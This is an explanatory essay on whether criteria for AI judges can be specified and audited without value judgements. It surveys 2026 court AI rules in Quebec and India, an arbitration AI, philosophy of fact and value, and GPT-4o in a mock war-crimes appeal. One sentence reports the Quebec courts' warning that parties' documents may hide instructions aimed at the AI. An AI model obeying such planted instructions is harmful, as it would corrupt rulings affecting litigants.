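# Can the criteria for an AI judge be specified and audited without human value judgements?

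## What algorithmic governance is and what an AI judge would be judged by

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make, or largely determine, decisions that bind the public. The term covers software that has calculated tax bills for decades, as well as proposals for AI systems to settle lawsuits or divide up a health budget. A person refused by a benefits system is bound by the decision and goes without the money unless an appeal succeeds, whereas anyone can ignore a chatbot's opinion of their legal rights.

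Suppose an AI tribunal decides a country's disability benefit claims. A claimant whose back pain keeps her from working sends in medical records, a form describing her ordinary day and a letter from her last employer. The system reads the file, applies the statute, grants or refuses the benefit and issues written reasons. No official opens the file unless she appeals.

This imaginary tribunal is an AI judge, meaning an AI system that decides individual disputes or claims under law. An AI governor chooses or ranks public policies, budgets or contracts. The same software would become an AI governor if the ministry asked it how much to spend on disability benefits, or which company should carry out the medical examinations. (In 2025, Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, covering public contracts.) An AI grader is a model that scores another AI system's output against written criteria,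 for instance by marking ten thousand of the tribunal's written reasons for clarity. Engineers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The name could be confusing here because a grader doesn't decide anyone's claim.

An evaluation criterion is a rule that says which decisions or outcomes count as better or worse, such as "refuse as few entitled people as possible" or "clear each claim within a month". Specifying a criterion means stating it precisely enough that engineers can build a machine to meet it or test whether a machine does. Even the one-month criterion isn't precise enough yet, because the month could start when the claim arrives or when the last medical record does, and someone has to decide whether one late claim in a hundred counts as failure. An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, made to hold someone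 accountable. An auditor might draw 500 decided claims, check them against the specification and publish the result, which a minister would then have to answer for.

### The case for AI judges and governors

Speed is usually the first criterion for an AI judge. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, the former UK justice secretary Robert Buckland starts with the Crown Courts of England and Wales, which had more than 60,000 cases outstanding at the end of 2022. He thinks AI could cut such backlogs at lower cost and make the courts accessible to people who cannot afford a lawyer. He also wonders whether guilty pleas, simple traffic offences and money claims, which are numerous and formulaic, need a fully qualified judge.

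Another attraction of an AI judge is consistency. Buckland cites American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Unless the second judge had far stronger cases, the outcome depended heavily on which judge an applicant got. An AI tribunal could give two claimants with the same spinal condition and the same records the same answer, but that answer could be wrong. Buckland worries at length that a system that learns from past asylum rulings will learn the past judges' prejudices along with the law.

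Another criterion is resistance to corruption. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay written for the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), describes a team of 20 people who must keep to 99.99% integrity, never taking a bribe and never deliberately deceiving anyone. The author writes, "Achieving this level of reliability with purely human oversight seems impractical." Few leaders would accept round-the-clock surveillance, but engineers can design an AI system for constant monitoring from the start. The essay later raises the target to "99.999% resistance to bribes or manipulation".

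That figure is an aspiration, and it could refer to rulings or to attempts to corrupt them. If it refers to rulings, a tribunal that decides 200,000 claims a year would issue two corrupt ones. If it refers to attempts, the result depends on how many people try, and a trick that works once on a piece of software tends to work again. The author also proposes something milder than an AI governor, an AI that advises leaders and helps auditors watch them while humans stay in charge.

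A machine also has no personal interest in the outcome, since it has no relatives among the claimants and does not run for re-election. Buckland cites studies in which judges' rulings shifted with the weather and the results of local sports teams, neither of which should affect software.

According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, the retired UK Supreme Court justice wrote in June 2026 that a judge's work "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", because it involves moral and emotional responses. He suspects that ministers will find the gains from AI disappointing. He also expects people to accept losing a case less readily when a machine decides it than when a person does, a prediction researchers could test.

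### Where things stand in late 2026

Buckland observed that most, if not all, AI used in judging assists a human judge. In 2026, senior judges in Quebec and India tried to keep AI in that role, while researchers elsewhere gave language models and US federal judges the same mock case to compare them.

In March, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, according to the lawyer Kyla Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026). On 22 April, the province's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because invented references were central to the award's reasoning, a sign of unsupervised AI use, according to the law firm BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). The Superior Court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) records that 22 volunteer judges,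 about 11% of the court's bench, tried AI agents in judicial work from December to March.

On 31 August the heads of Quebec's courts, from the Court of Appeal down to the municipal courts, signed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under these guidelines, no judge may delegate any part of deciding a case to a generative AI system (one that produces text or other content, such as a chatbot), however sophisticated it is. Judges should not use such a system to weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons, and they cannot blame a mistake on the tool. With care, they may use it to polish the wording of text they have already written, but not of draft judgments. They may also use it to build a chronology from facts they have already identified, or to summarise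 a document.

The guidelines distinguish two kinds of selection in a summary. Descriptive selection reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order. Normative selection decides what is relevant, decisive or credible, and the courts reserve it for the judge. On the disability claim, a judge could have the tool list everything the claimant's doctor wrote, with dates, but could not ask it which finding decides the case. This distinction seems hard to maintain in practice, since any summary shorter than its original leaves something out.

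The courts also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the AI.

It is less clear how firmly the guidelines bind anyone. The courts call them recommendations in both the text and the 4 September press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), but the sentence on delegation reads as a flat prohibition. Lee points out that judges need not disclose their use of AI, so a losing party's best clue is a citation to a source that doesn't exist. The guidelines also deal with generative AI, so a simpler program that scored disability claims from a checklist would seem to fall outside their wording.

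India's national rules are still a draft. The Supreme Court of India released its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment on 3 June and later moved the deadline to 15 July (Supreme Court of India, 2026). On 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as draft rules. Under the draft, no court may reach a judgment, order or finding through "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". No AI system may adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, which means that human review is mandatory and a person keeps final authority and responsibility. The draft also forbids risk scores that estimate whether an accused person will flee or reoffend, and no authority could relax any of these prohibitions.

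Because of the word "alone", a judge who reads the AI's analysis, evaluates it independently and agrees with it stays within the rules, even though the draft defines algorithmic decision-making broadly enough to include a computer output that merely informs a decision. The draft also includes a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. The High Court of the state of Gujarat is stricter. Its policy of 4 April keeps AI out of every form of judicial decision-making, as Prasad (2026) reported in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. According to Scroll, the ban applies even when a judge reviews the output.

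A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in US federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case, "without any discretionary human thought". He argued that such a ruling was not a judicial act, so the immunity that shields judges from civil suits should not protect her. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in August 2026, reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute arose from a case pending before the defendant. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who reported the decision in Reason, notes that it holds even if the allegation is true, which nobody has established. The decision blocks a civil suit but does not license judges to hand their cases to AI, and a party in the same position can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint.

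The closest thing to a working AI judge operates outside the courts, in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it and to treat the result, called an award, as binding. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must opt in, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. The system was trained on the association's past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to the law firm Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*. It reads the submissions and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews and edits the draft, signs the final award and remains responsible for it. The American Arbitration Association (2025) calls the system's output "a recommended award—not a final decision".

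The association's fact sheet also advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20–25%. These percentages cannot be based on the service's awards, because the fact sheet dates from October 2025, before the service opened. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had still not issued its first award by March 2026.

Quebec's courts ask their judges not to leave the drafting of reasons to AI. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), takes a similar position. De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has authored and can defend, and that AI may support a decision only while those reasons remain the operative legal act. An arbitrator who signed a machine's draft after light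 edits would struggle to pass that test. But De Oliveira wrote the test for courts, and an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' consent.

### Is the tribunal any good?

Suppose the country goes ahead with its disability tribunal, and the ministry pilots two versions while human tribunal members decide the same claims. (The figures are invented.) Version A answers in two days and agrees with the human members on 93% of claims. Version B takes nine days and agrees with them on 86%. But 12% of appeals against version A's refusals succeed, compared with 5% of appeals against version B's.

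A minister with a backlog will like version A, and so will anyone who thinks the human members generally get it right. An adviser to claimants will probably prefer B, unless its letters are so forbidding that people with good cases never appeal. More testing would make all of these numbers more precise and show whether the letters have that effect. It would not rank the two versions, because nobody has yet said how many days of delay are worth accepting to avoid a wrongful refusal, or whether agreeing with the human members is a merit at all.

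The documents of 2026 mostly do not yet specify the criteria. Quebec's courts want rigorous evaluation of any tool meant to assist judges, to ensure that it meets institutional standards, but they do not list those standards. India's draft calls for periodic technical, legal and ethical audits to decide whether a system stays in use, and leaves the minimum standards to a body that it would create. At the American Arbitration Association, according to Quinn Emanuel, a human arbitrator checks the machine's work for reasoning and accuracy. Someone still has to specify what "accurate" and "fair" mean before an engineer can build to those criteria or an auditor can test against them.

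The system's designers are the people who choose, encode or weight the criteria, whether they are engineers, vendors, officials or members of a standards committee. A value judgement is a judgement, not settled by the facts alone, that something is good, bad, fair or more important than something else. Can the designers state what a good tribunal does precisely enough to build one, and can an auditor then check the tribunal against that statement, without anyone making a value judgement?

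## The argument that value judgements cannot be removed, only moved

The relocation objection is the claim that automating a decision moves its value judgements to whoever sets the criteria and does not remove them. Applied to an AI judge, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can build or test an AI judge without an evaluation criterion that ranks some decisions above others.
2. No set of facts alone yields that criterion.
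3. So someone's value judgement selects it.
4. The selected criterion shapes every decision the system goes on to make.

Conclusion: the political choice has moved to the designers.

The ministry that piloted two versions of the disability tribunal faced the problem described in premise 1. It had figures for speed, agreement with human members and successful appeals, but still had no ranking of the two versions. Engineers who let the system learn from old case files are still choosing a criterion, which is agreement with the old decisions.

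*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) compares the usual ways of building an AI judge to leaving children with a babysitter. Engineers can write rules, like parents who leave a meal plan, or give a model an objective and let it work out the details, like parents who just say "healthy but tasty". Either way, the parents settle many dinners with one decision, which is the point of premise 4. Cox adds that a rule-based AI judge needs a more complete theory of judging than most human judges have ever worked out, because it must return an answer in every possible case, even if it picks that answer at random.

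Premise 3 does not quite follow, because a threshold may get into the tribunal by accident, as when an engineer copies it from last year's software without thinking about it. Claimants would still be subject to a ranking of outcomes that nobody had judged to be good. Cox makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where developers and regulators must either make the normative choices or leave them to chance. Premise 3 should therefore allow for accident as well as judgement, though this hardly makes the objection less worrying.

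### No removal, transfer and harm

People who argue that value judgements can only be moved often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength. The no-removal claim is that every AI judge has value judgements built into it somewhere. The transfer claim is that designers now make the judgements that legislators, judges or tribunal members used to make. The harm claim is that government gets worse as a result.

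The four premises support the claim that value judgements cannot be removed, but whether they are transferred to designers depends on who made the choices. If parliament wrote into the statute that one wrongful refusal is as bad as thirty days of delay, the engineers would only encode the legislature's choice. In practice, statutes are rarely so specific, and "designers" here includes officials as well as engineers and vendors, so some transfer is almost certain. The claim worth debating is that engineers and vendors come to decide questions that a legislature or a court used to decide.

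One can accept both of these claims and still deny that they show any harm. The law professor Aziz Huq, whom Cox quotes at length, says that machine decisions only seem to lack reasoned judgements, because people have already built those judgements into the software before anyone uses it. Huq says people can demand a "well-calibrated" machine, but he does not infer that they have a general right to a human decision. He makes an exception for fields, perhaps including adjudication, where many of the questions are about values.

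Cox replies that a right to a better decision is "cold comfort" to people who are unsure what a better decision is, and distinguishes this uncertainty from a failure of specification. In a children's television programme, the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. Better engineering could have helped the children, who knew what they wanted but specified it badly, but it could not help a ministry that doesn't know how much delay to accept in order to avoid a wrongful refusal.

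### From facts to a criterion

Premise 2 goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume notices that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, then switch without warning to statements about what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wants a reason for it, and he cannot see how anyone could deduce it from the earlier statements. In the preceding paragraph, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact that makes it vicious. The reader finds motives, passions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object."

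In the pilot, version A answers seven days sooner than version B, but appeals against A's refusals succeed more than twice as often as appeals against B's. Here too, the ministry cannot deduce from these figures, or from a thousand more like them, that it ought to buy B. It also needs a premise such as "avoiding a wrongful refusal is worth a week's delay", which is a value judgement.

The relocation objection depends only on Hume's Law, the principle that no valid argument (trivial ones aside) leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion. It does not depend on Hume's further view that vice lies in the observer's feeling of disapproval. Premise 2 also doesn't make every criterion politically controversial, because some of the missing value premises will be uncontroversial. For example, "a tribunal ought to follow the statute" is a value premise that hardly anyone disputes.

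#### Could an AI discover the right values?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there may be a fact about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a wrongful refusal, and a capable enough AI might find it. Premise 2 would then be false as worded. Changing "facts" to "non-evaluative facts" repairs it. As Väyrynen points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2025), an is-ought gap can exist even if values are a special kind of fact. But the realist could still say that the criterion is something to discover, and that nobody needs to make a political choice about it.

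Suppose the tribunal's software reports that one wrongful refusal is exactly as bad as forty days of delay. Officials have to decide whether to believe it. If they accept the figure because it fits their verdicts on cases they feel sure about, they are relying on their own value judgements. If they accept it because the software's method is reliable, they need grounds for calling a method of moral discovery reliable, and the obvious test is whether it gives the right answer in cases where they already know it. In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm quotes Cardinal Mercier's more general argument that no external authority can supply the ultimate criterion of truth, because anyone who doubts the rest of their beliefs can doubt the authority too.

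A realist can answer that this argument would also count against telescopes and drug trials, which people trust. That seems right, but the cases still differ in degree. Engineers with rival theories of bridges agree about which bridges fell down, whereas people with rival views of disability benefits often disagree even about whether a particular refusal was right. An AI might still persuade nearly everyone with arguments they could follow and check. The public would then have certified the discovery by its own moral judgement, so the claim that value judgements cannot be removed would still hold, although that judgement might be much better than before.

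#### Standards internal to a practice

Another reply to premise 2 compares judging to a game. A chess program that checkmates its opponent has done better than one that resigns, and we can say so without a view about what is valuable in life because the rules fix what counts as winning. If judging has internal standards of this kind, such as applying the statute and hearing both sides, engineers could build an AI judge to meet them without addressing larger questions of value.

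Franco (2024) describes a related view held by the philosopher of science Herbert Feigl, that once people have adopted a goal, whether something serves it is an empirical question. People can even make a value term factual by stipulating a definition, which is how Feigl thought "healthy" works in medicine. But no experiment can test such a definition, and other definitions remain possible.

Chess is an easy case because the rules give each player one aim. A disability tribunal has to be quick, accurate and affordable, and its letters have to make sense to people who are ill. The practice of adjudication doesn't determine how much weight each of these aims should get. According to Cox, Huq criticised a proposal for automated legal "micro-directives" on similar grounds, because it assumed that the law pursues a single goal such as efficiency. So internal standards can supply part of a criterion,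 and they might rule out a tribunal that ignores the statute, but they aren't enough for the ministry to choose between versions A and B. Claimants also can't opt out of the process, which gives them a complaint against bad rules that chess players don't have.

### Nagel's two kinds of value judgement

The chess reply does suggest that value judgements might enter only once, when someone adopts the standard, and that everything afterwards might be a matter of fact. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel drew the distinction this would require in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961).

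Nagel's example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and, among other things, is worse at keeping its temperature constant. A researcher who examines an animal and concludes that it is anaemic has made what he calls a characterising value judgement, an estimate of how far a case fits a recognised standard. A researcher who says that anaemia is bad for the animal has made an appraising value judgement, which approves or disapproves. Nobody can consistently deplore the animal's anaemia without first judging that it is anaemic, but a researcher can make the diagnosis without appraising the condition.

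In the disability claim, "she cannot sit for thirty minutes, so she meets the test" is a characterising judgement, and "the test should be thirty minutes and not ten" is an appraising one. If the two can always be separated this clearly, legislators or designers could do all the appraising when they write the criterion. The AI judge would then only characterise, as would an auditor who checked a sample of 500 decided claims against the test. Value judgements would remain, but in one document that anybody could read and challenge. This is probably the most attractive reply to the relocation objection for people who want AI judges, because it concedes that value judgements are not removed and still makes auditing a factual exercise.

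Nagel extended the point to means and ends. A man who needs a car can borrow from a bank or from friends, but he would hate to owe his friends a favour. His dislike affects which loan he takes, but not whether either loan would get him the car. Similarly, an AI could correctly identify which procedures would halve the tribunal's backlog, and a ministry could still refuse some of them as degrading to claimants.

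Nagel thought people could separate the two judgements in principle, but not easily. The "normal" number of red cells varies with age and altitude, so even "anaemic" has a vague boundary. He thought that advising researchers to state all their values in advance "verges on being a counsel of perfection", since people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He put more trust in criticism from other researchers who don't share those assumptions. An auditor also has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

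### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Value judgements could be confined to the choice of criterion only if what the criterion requires could be described neutrally. Legal standards often use words such as "cruel", which express what philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call thick concepts. Calling a punishment cruel both condemns it and partly describes it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate with hardly any description. Väyrynen explains that Williams held thick concepts to be both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether one applies depends on how things are, and if it does apply, somebody often has a reason to act.

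"Reasonable care", a standard test in negligence law, seems closer to the thin end. It describes caution about risks to other people, but "reasonable" doesn't specify how much caution is enough.

Thick concepts may offer a way around premise 2. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that if a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, then it is rude, because of what "rude" means. "Rude" is a criticism, so an evaluation would follow from a fact. A common reply, which Väyrynen sets out, applies the same argument to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. From "this is an overt sexual display" it would follow that the display is lewd, and so bad in a certain way. Yet someone can accept the description and see nothing bad in the display. The reply is not conclusive, because this person may be like someone who agrees that a thing is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. Still,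 a designer who wanted to derive a criterion for "cruel" from neutral facts would need Foot's inference to hold for contested words, where it looks weakest.

Thick concepts are also a problem for Nagel's proposal. He recognised that people who call an action cruel usually condemn it as well as describe it, and he thought the same of a physicist who calls a pump inefficient. But he said the two judgements can be separated in both cases. Williams denied this, and so did Hilary Putnam, whose *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) has a chapter called "The Entanglement of Fact and Value". They held that a thick concept fuses description and evaluation, with no neutral part that a programmer could extract.

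The argument most often cited for this view comes from the philosopher John McDowell. In Väyrynen's reconstruction, if "lewd" were a neutral description with disapproval attached, an outsider could learn the description alone and sort new cases exactly as the word's users do. But an outsider who cannot even imagine holding the sexual morality behind the word could not do this. So no neutral description covers the same cases as "lewd".

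Väyrynen thinks philosophers often draw too strong a conclusion from this. Someone can hold that "selfish" has separate descriptive and evaluative parts and still deny that a neutral definition would pick out all and only the selfish acts. On Stephan Burton's analysis, for example, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", and which instances count varies with the context. The difference between the two positions matters to philosophers of language but has little practical effect for engineers, because neither position gives them a neutral definition to put in the specification.

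A language model can apply "cruel" to new cases even if nobody has given it a definition. It may have learned a huge non-evaluative pattern, a possibility that McDowell's second step has to rule out, or it may have absorbed the outlook of the people who wrote its training text. It is hard to see how an engineer would tell which. In both cases, people who used the word to condemn things wrote much of the text the model learned from, so their values would have entered through the examples rather than through any criterion the designers wrote down.

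Suppose the statute refuses benefit to anyone who "could reasonably take paid work". The designers could replace this with "can sit for thirty minutes". The claimant with back pain can sit for forty minutes but then has to lie down for two hours, so the tribunal refuses her. An auditor can check the refusal against the specification and find it correct without making a value judgement. If the designers instead leave "reasonably" in and let the system apply it, an auditor who doubts the refusal has to decide how much work it is reasonable to ask of a person in pain. The auditor is then making an appraising judgement, perhaps years after the criterion was chosen.

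Nagel's distinction therefore confines values to the choice of criterion only when the designers have translated the standard into neutral terms. Choosing the translation is also an appraising judgement, and it can take the benefit away from people the statute meant to cover. This judgement can be hard to spot in a technical document, where "thirty minutes" looks like a measurement.

### The regress of criteria

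Once someone has chosen a criterion, a claimant can ask why it is the right one. The ministry might answer that its criterion produces the greatest total welfare, but total welfare is another criterion, and the claimant can ask why that is the right one too.

Chisholm thought this one of the hardest problems in philosophy, and explained it with apples. To sort good apples from bad ones, people need a method of telling them apart. But to check that the method works, they must already know which apples are good. The problem doesn't come up with real apples because everyone has tasted a few. Chisholm was concerned with beliefs, and DePaul (1988) applied the problem to morality in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*. For the tribunal, the ministry needs a criterion to identify good rulings, but to test the criterion it needs some rulings it already knows are good.

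Chisholm preferred to start from particular cases, which he called particularism. The ministry would collect fifty claims with obvious answers and keep whichever criterion got them right. Chisholm admitted that this begs the question against anyone who doubts the fifty answers. It also tends not to help with hard claims, where the ministry most needs it, because many criteria will agree about the fifty obvious claims and differ only on the hard ones.

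Chisholm called the reverse approach methodism. It starts from a general criterion and accepts whatever it implies. He objected that the starting point is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". He thought Hume had shown the danger by adopting a strict test of knowledge that left him unable to say that there are trees or houses. A ministry that started from "minimise spending per claim" and never looked at individual cases would have no way of noticing when the tribunal began refusing people who were dying.

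In reflective equilibrium, the coherence method that the political philosopher John Rawls made famous, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other until the whole set is coherent. DePaul defends a method of this kind for ethics. Critics object that the judgements people begin with have no special authority, and that making prejudices coherent does not justify them. Two groups that begin with different judgements may also reach different conclusions. DePaul treats the chance of agreement as an empirical question. That question matters for a public tribunal, because a criterion that is coherent only from the ministry's point of view won't satisfy the claimants.

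The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes a variation by Earl Conee that starts from how things seem and assumes no answers in advance. It may avoid begging the question, but it lets people use a method to show that the same method is good. Philosophers disagree about whether this circularity is harmless.

A sceptic would conclude that nobody can know which criterion is right. Chisholm replied that the sceptic also begs the question, by assuming that neither the cases nor the criterion can come first. Robert Amico proposed to dissolve the problem by arguing that people can stop looking for an answer once they see that none could satisfy the sceptic. Sharon Ryan objected that this sounds like agreeing with the sceptic. A tribunal still has to decide disability claims, and if it used no criterion, its decisions would be hard to defend to the people it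 refused.

Designers who are torn between criteria face the regress in practice. Cox argues that if they simply build the criterion they find most plausible, they ignore how much is at stake if they are wrong. Suppose they are 90% confident in a strict reading of the statute and 10% confident in a generous one. (The numbers from here on are only illustrative.) A doubtful claim comes in. On the strict reading, granting it would be a minor mistake, whose harm they score as 1. On the generous reading, refusing it would be a grave mistake, whose harm they score as 50. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for granting and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for refusing. A tribunal built on the strict reading alone would refuse the claim, although by this reckoning it should grant it.

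The result depends on setting the ratio at 50. Below 9, the calculation favours refusing. Cox acknowledges that rival theories of judging may have no common scale for comparing their mistakes, and that nobody has solved this problem. Whoever sets the ratio makes another value judgement, and a rule for setting ratios would need its own justification.

Governments usually stop the regress by giving a body such as parliament the power to decide. Its vote can settle which ratio the tribunal must use without showing that the ratio is right. Human tribunals stop the regress in much the same way, so it counts against them as much as against an AI judge. The regress supports the claim that value judgements cannot be removed, but not the claim that moving them to designers does harm, which depends on whether designers choose better or worse than officials using their discretion.

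## What counts as a correct decision by a judge

To report how accurate an AI judge is, someone has to supply a reference answer for each case, which is the answer scored as correct. In the disability tribunal pilot, the ministry used the human members' decisions as the reference answers and never said why. It could have used at least four other sources, and these can give different answers for the same claim even when everyone agrees on the facts.

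Take the claimant who can sit for forty minutes but then has to lie down for two hours. The statute refuses benefit to anyone who "could reasonably take paid work". Suppose an appeal court has ruled that this covers anyone who can sit for thirty minutes at a stretch, and the AI tribunal follows the ruling and refuses her claim. (The court, the readers and their votes are imaginary.)

| Standard | What happened | Is the refusal correct? |
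|---|---|---|
| Conformity to legal doctrine | The thirty-minute ruling covers her | Yes |
| Agreement with human judges | Seven of ten tribunal members who read her file would have granted the claim | No |
| Survival on appeal | She was too ill to meet the deadline, so the refusal stands | Yes, by default |
| Persuading expert readers | Six of ten retired judges preferred the refusal letter, which left out the two hours, to a letter granting the claim | Yes |
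| Acceptance by the parties | The ministry accepts the refusal and she doesn't | No |

Three of the five standards support the refusal and two count against it. Deciding by this count adds a further criterion, and a strange one, because it gives a missed deadline as much weight as a binding precedent.

### Doctrine, agreement and appeal

Conformity to doctrine works well on this claim because the appeal court has supplied a number. Without that ruling, the tribunal would have only the word "reasonably" to apply. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, list open clauses of this kind among the main difficulties for an AI judge. They also point out that judges have to rule even when the law is unclear, so the tribunal couldn't leave such claims undecided.

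Even a rule that looks precise may need interpreting before anyone can score against it. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) discusses the radar system that has called balls and strikes in the top tier of minor-league baseball. Even its critics accept that it is more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. But the official strike zone is three-dimensional, so a pitch that only clips the bottom of its front edge is a strike. Human umpires usually call that pitch a ball, as players and fans expect. Baseball's officials later switched the electronic zone to two dimensions, so the system's accuracy is measured against a zone that people had to choose first.

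Agreement with human judges is easy to measure, since the courts already hold the decisions, but a system would score lower for avoiding the judges' mistakes. Comparing it with the majority view of several judges can help. Hasday appeals to the Condorcet Jury Theorem, by which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more than half the time. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time, their majority is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of cases. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge, at 35%. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists independently of the votes, so it can't be used to define what makes an answer right.

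A different objection is that even perfect agreement would not be enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would still be undesirable as a judge, because its predictions would come from correlations among things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. A claimant who only wants the right result may not mind this, but one who thinks the state owes her a reason probably will, because the correlation that led the system to refuse her claim doesn't justify the refusal.

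Hasday also proposes comparing human and AI judges by how often their decisions match those reached on appeal. The legal system already recognises the authority of appeal decisions, but people who appeal are not a random sample. If the tribunal refuses 1,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 24 of them win, then 12% of appeals succeed and 97.6% of refusals stand, but nobody has checked the other 800. The ministry could pay appeal judges to decide a random sample of refusals. That would solve the sampling problem, but the standard would again be agreement with human judges, only more senior ones.

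### Persuasion and acceptance

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) tries to avoid the question of correctness. Observers differ about what is fair, wise or correct, and a single observer can find several answers defensible, so Volokh would score judges by how often their opinions persuade expert readers. In Volokh's Modified John Henry Test, an AI and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of retired judges reads the opinions without knowing which ones the AI wrote. The AI passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human judge does.

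The AI could choose its rulings by the same method. It would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and issue the one it rated most persuasive. Volokh limits this test to questions of what the law is and how it applies. He would test findings of fact using recorded testimony from a mix of honest, lying and mistaken witnesses.

Volokh argues that judges already write to persuade the parties, their colleagues and higher courts. Trial judges in Pennsylvania often end an opinion by saying the appeal court should affirm their order. Volokh also expects retired judges to be good at resisting manipulation, after decades of listening to lawyers.

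That might protect the panel from bad arguments, but not from omissions. In the imaginary case, the retired judges preferred a letter that left out the two hours the claimant spends lying down, and they could have caught the omission only by reading her file. The test also depends on who sits on the panel. Ten judges who think a precedent should settle the matter would probably pass different machines from ten who think a harsh result is a reason to look again. So whoever appoints the panel strongly influences the criterion.

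Acceptance by the parties is a difficult test of correctness because one of them usually loses. It may still capture something important, namely whether the loser thinks anyone listened to her. Volokh says one purpose of an opinion is to show the parties that the judge has considered their arguments. But people sometimes accept a wrong decision because the letter was kindly worded, or because they are too tired to fight it. A ministry could raise acceptance by improving its letters while its rulings got worse.

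### A war crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran have run two experiments in which conforming to doctrine did not mean agreeing with human judges. The first, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), repeated a 2016 study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges.

The case was based on that of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, whom an international tribunal convicted in 2011 of aiding and abetting war crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The tribunal's appeal judges required specific direction in 2004, overturned Perišić's conviction for lack of it in 2013, and held in another case in 2014 that it was unnecessary. If a correct decision is one that survives appeal, the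 judges who convicted him were wrong, but they might have been right if the appeal had been decided a year later.

Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an hour to decide a version of the appeal, varying the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received the 2014 precedent, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received the 2004 one, which favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had later joined a reconciliation commission or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as evidence about his intent.

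The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. In a later study, Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and were not significantly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for it, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. It behaved much like the students. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply roughly these rates of upholding the conviction:

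| | Precedent favours upholding | Precedent favours reversing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. But GPT-4o also upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured reversing them, so it did not always follow precedent. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, which it could have learned because appeal courts usually affirm. The precedents were also persuasive, not binding, so even a strict judge was free to depart from them.

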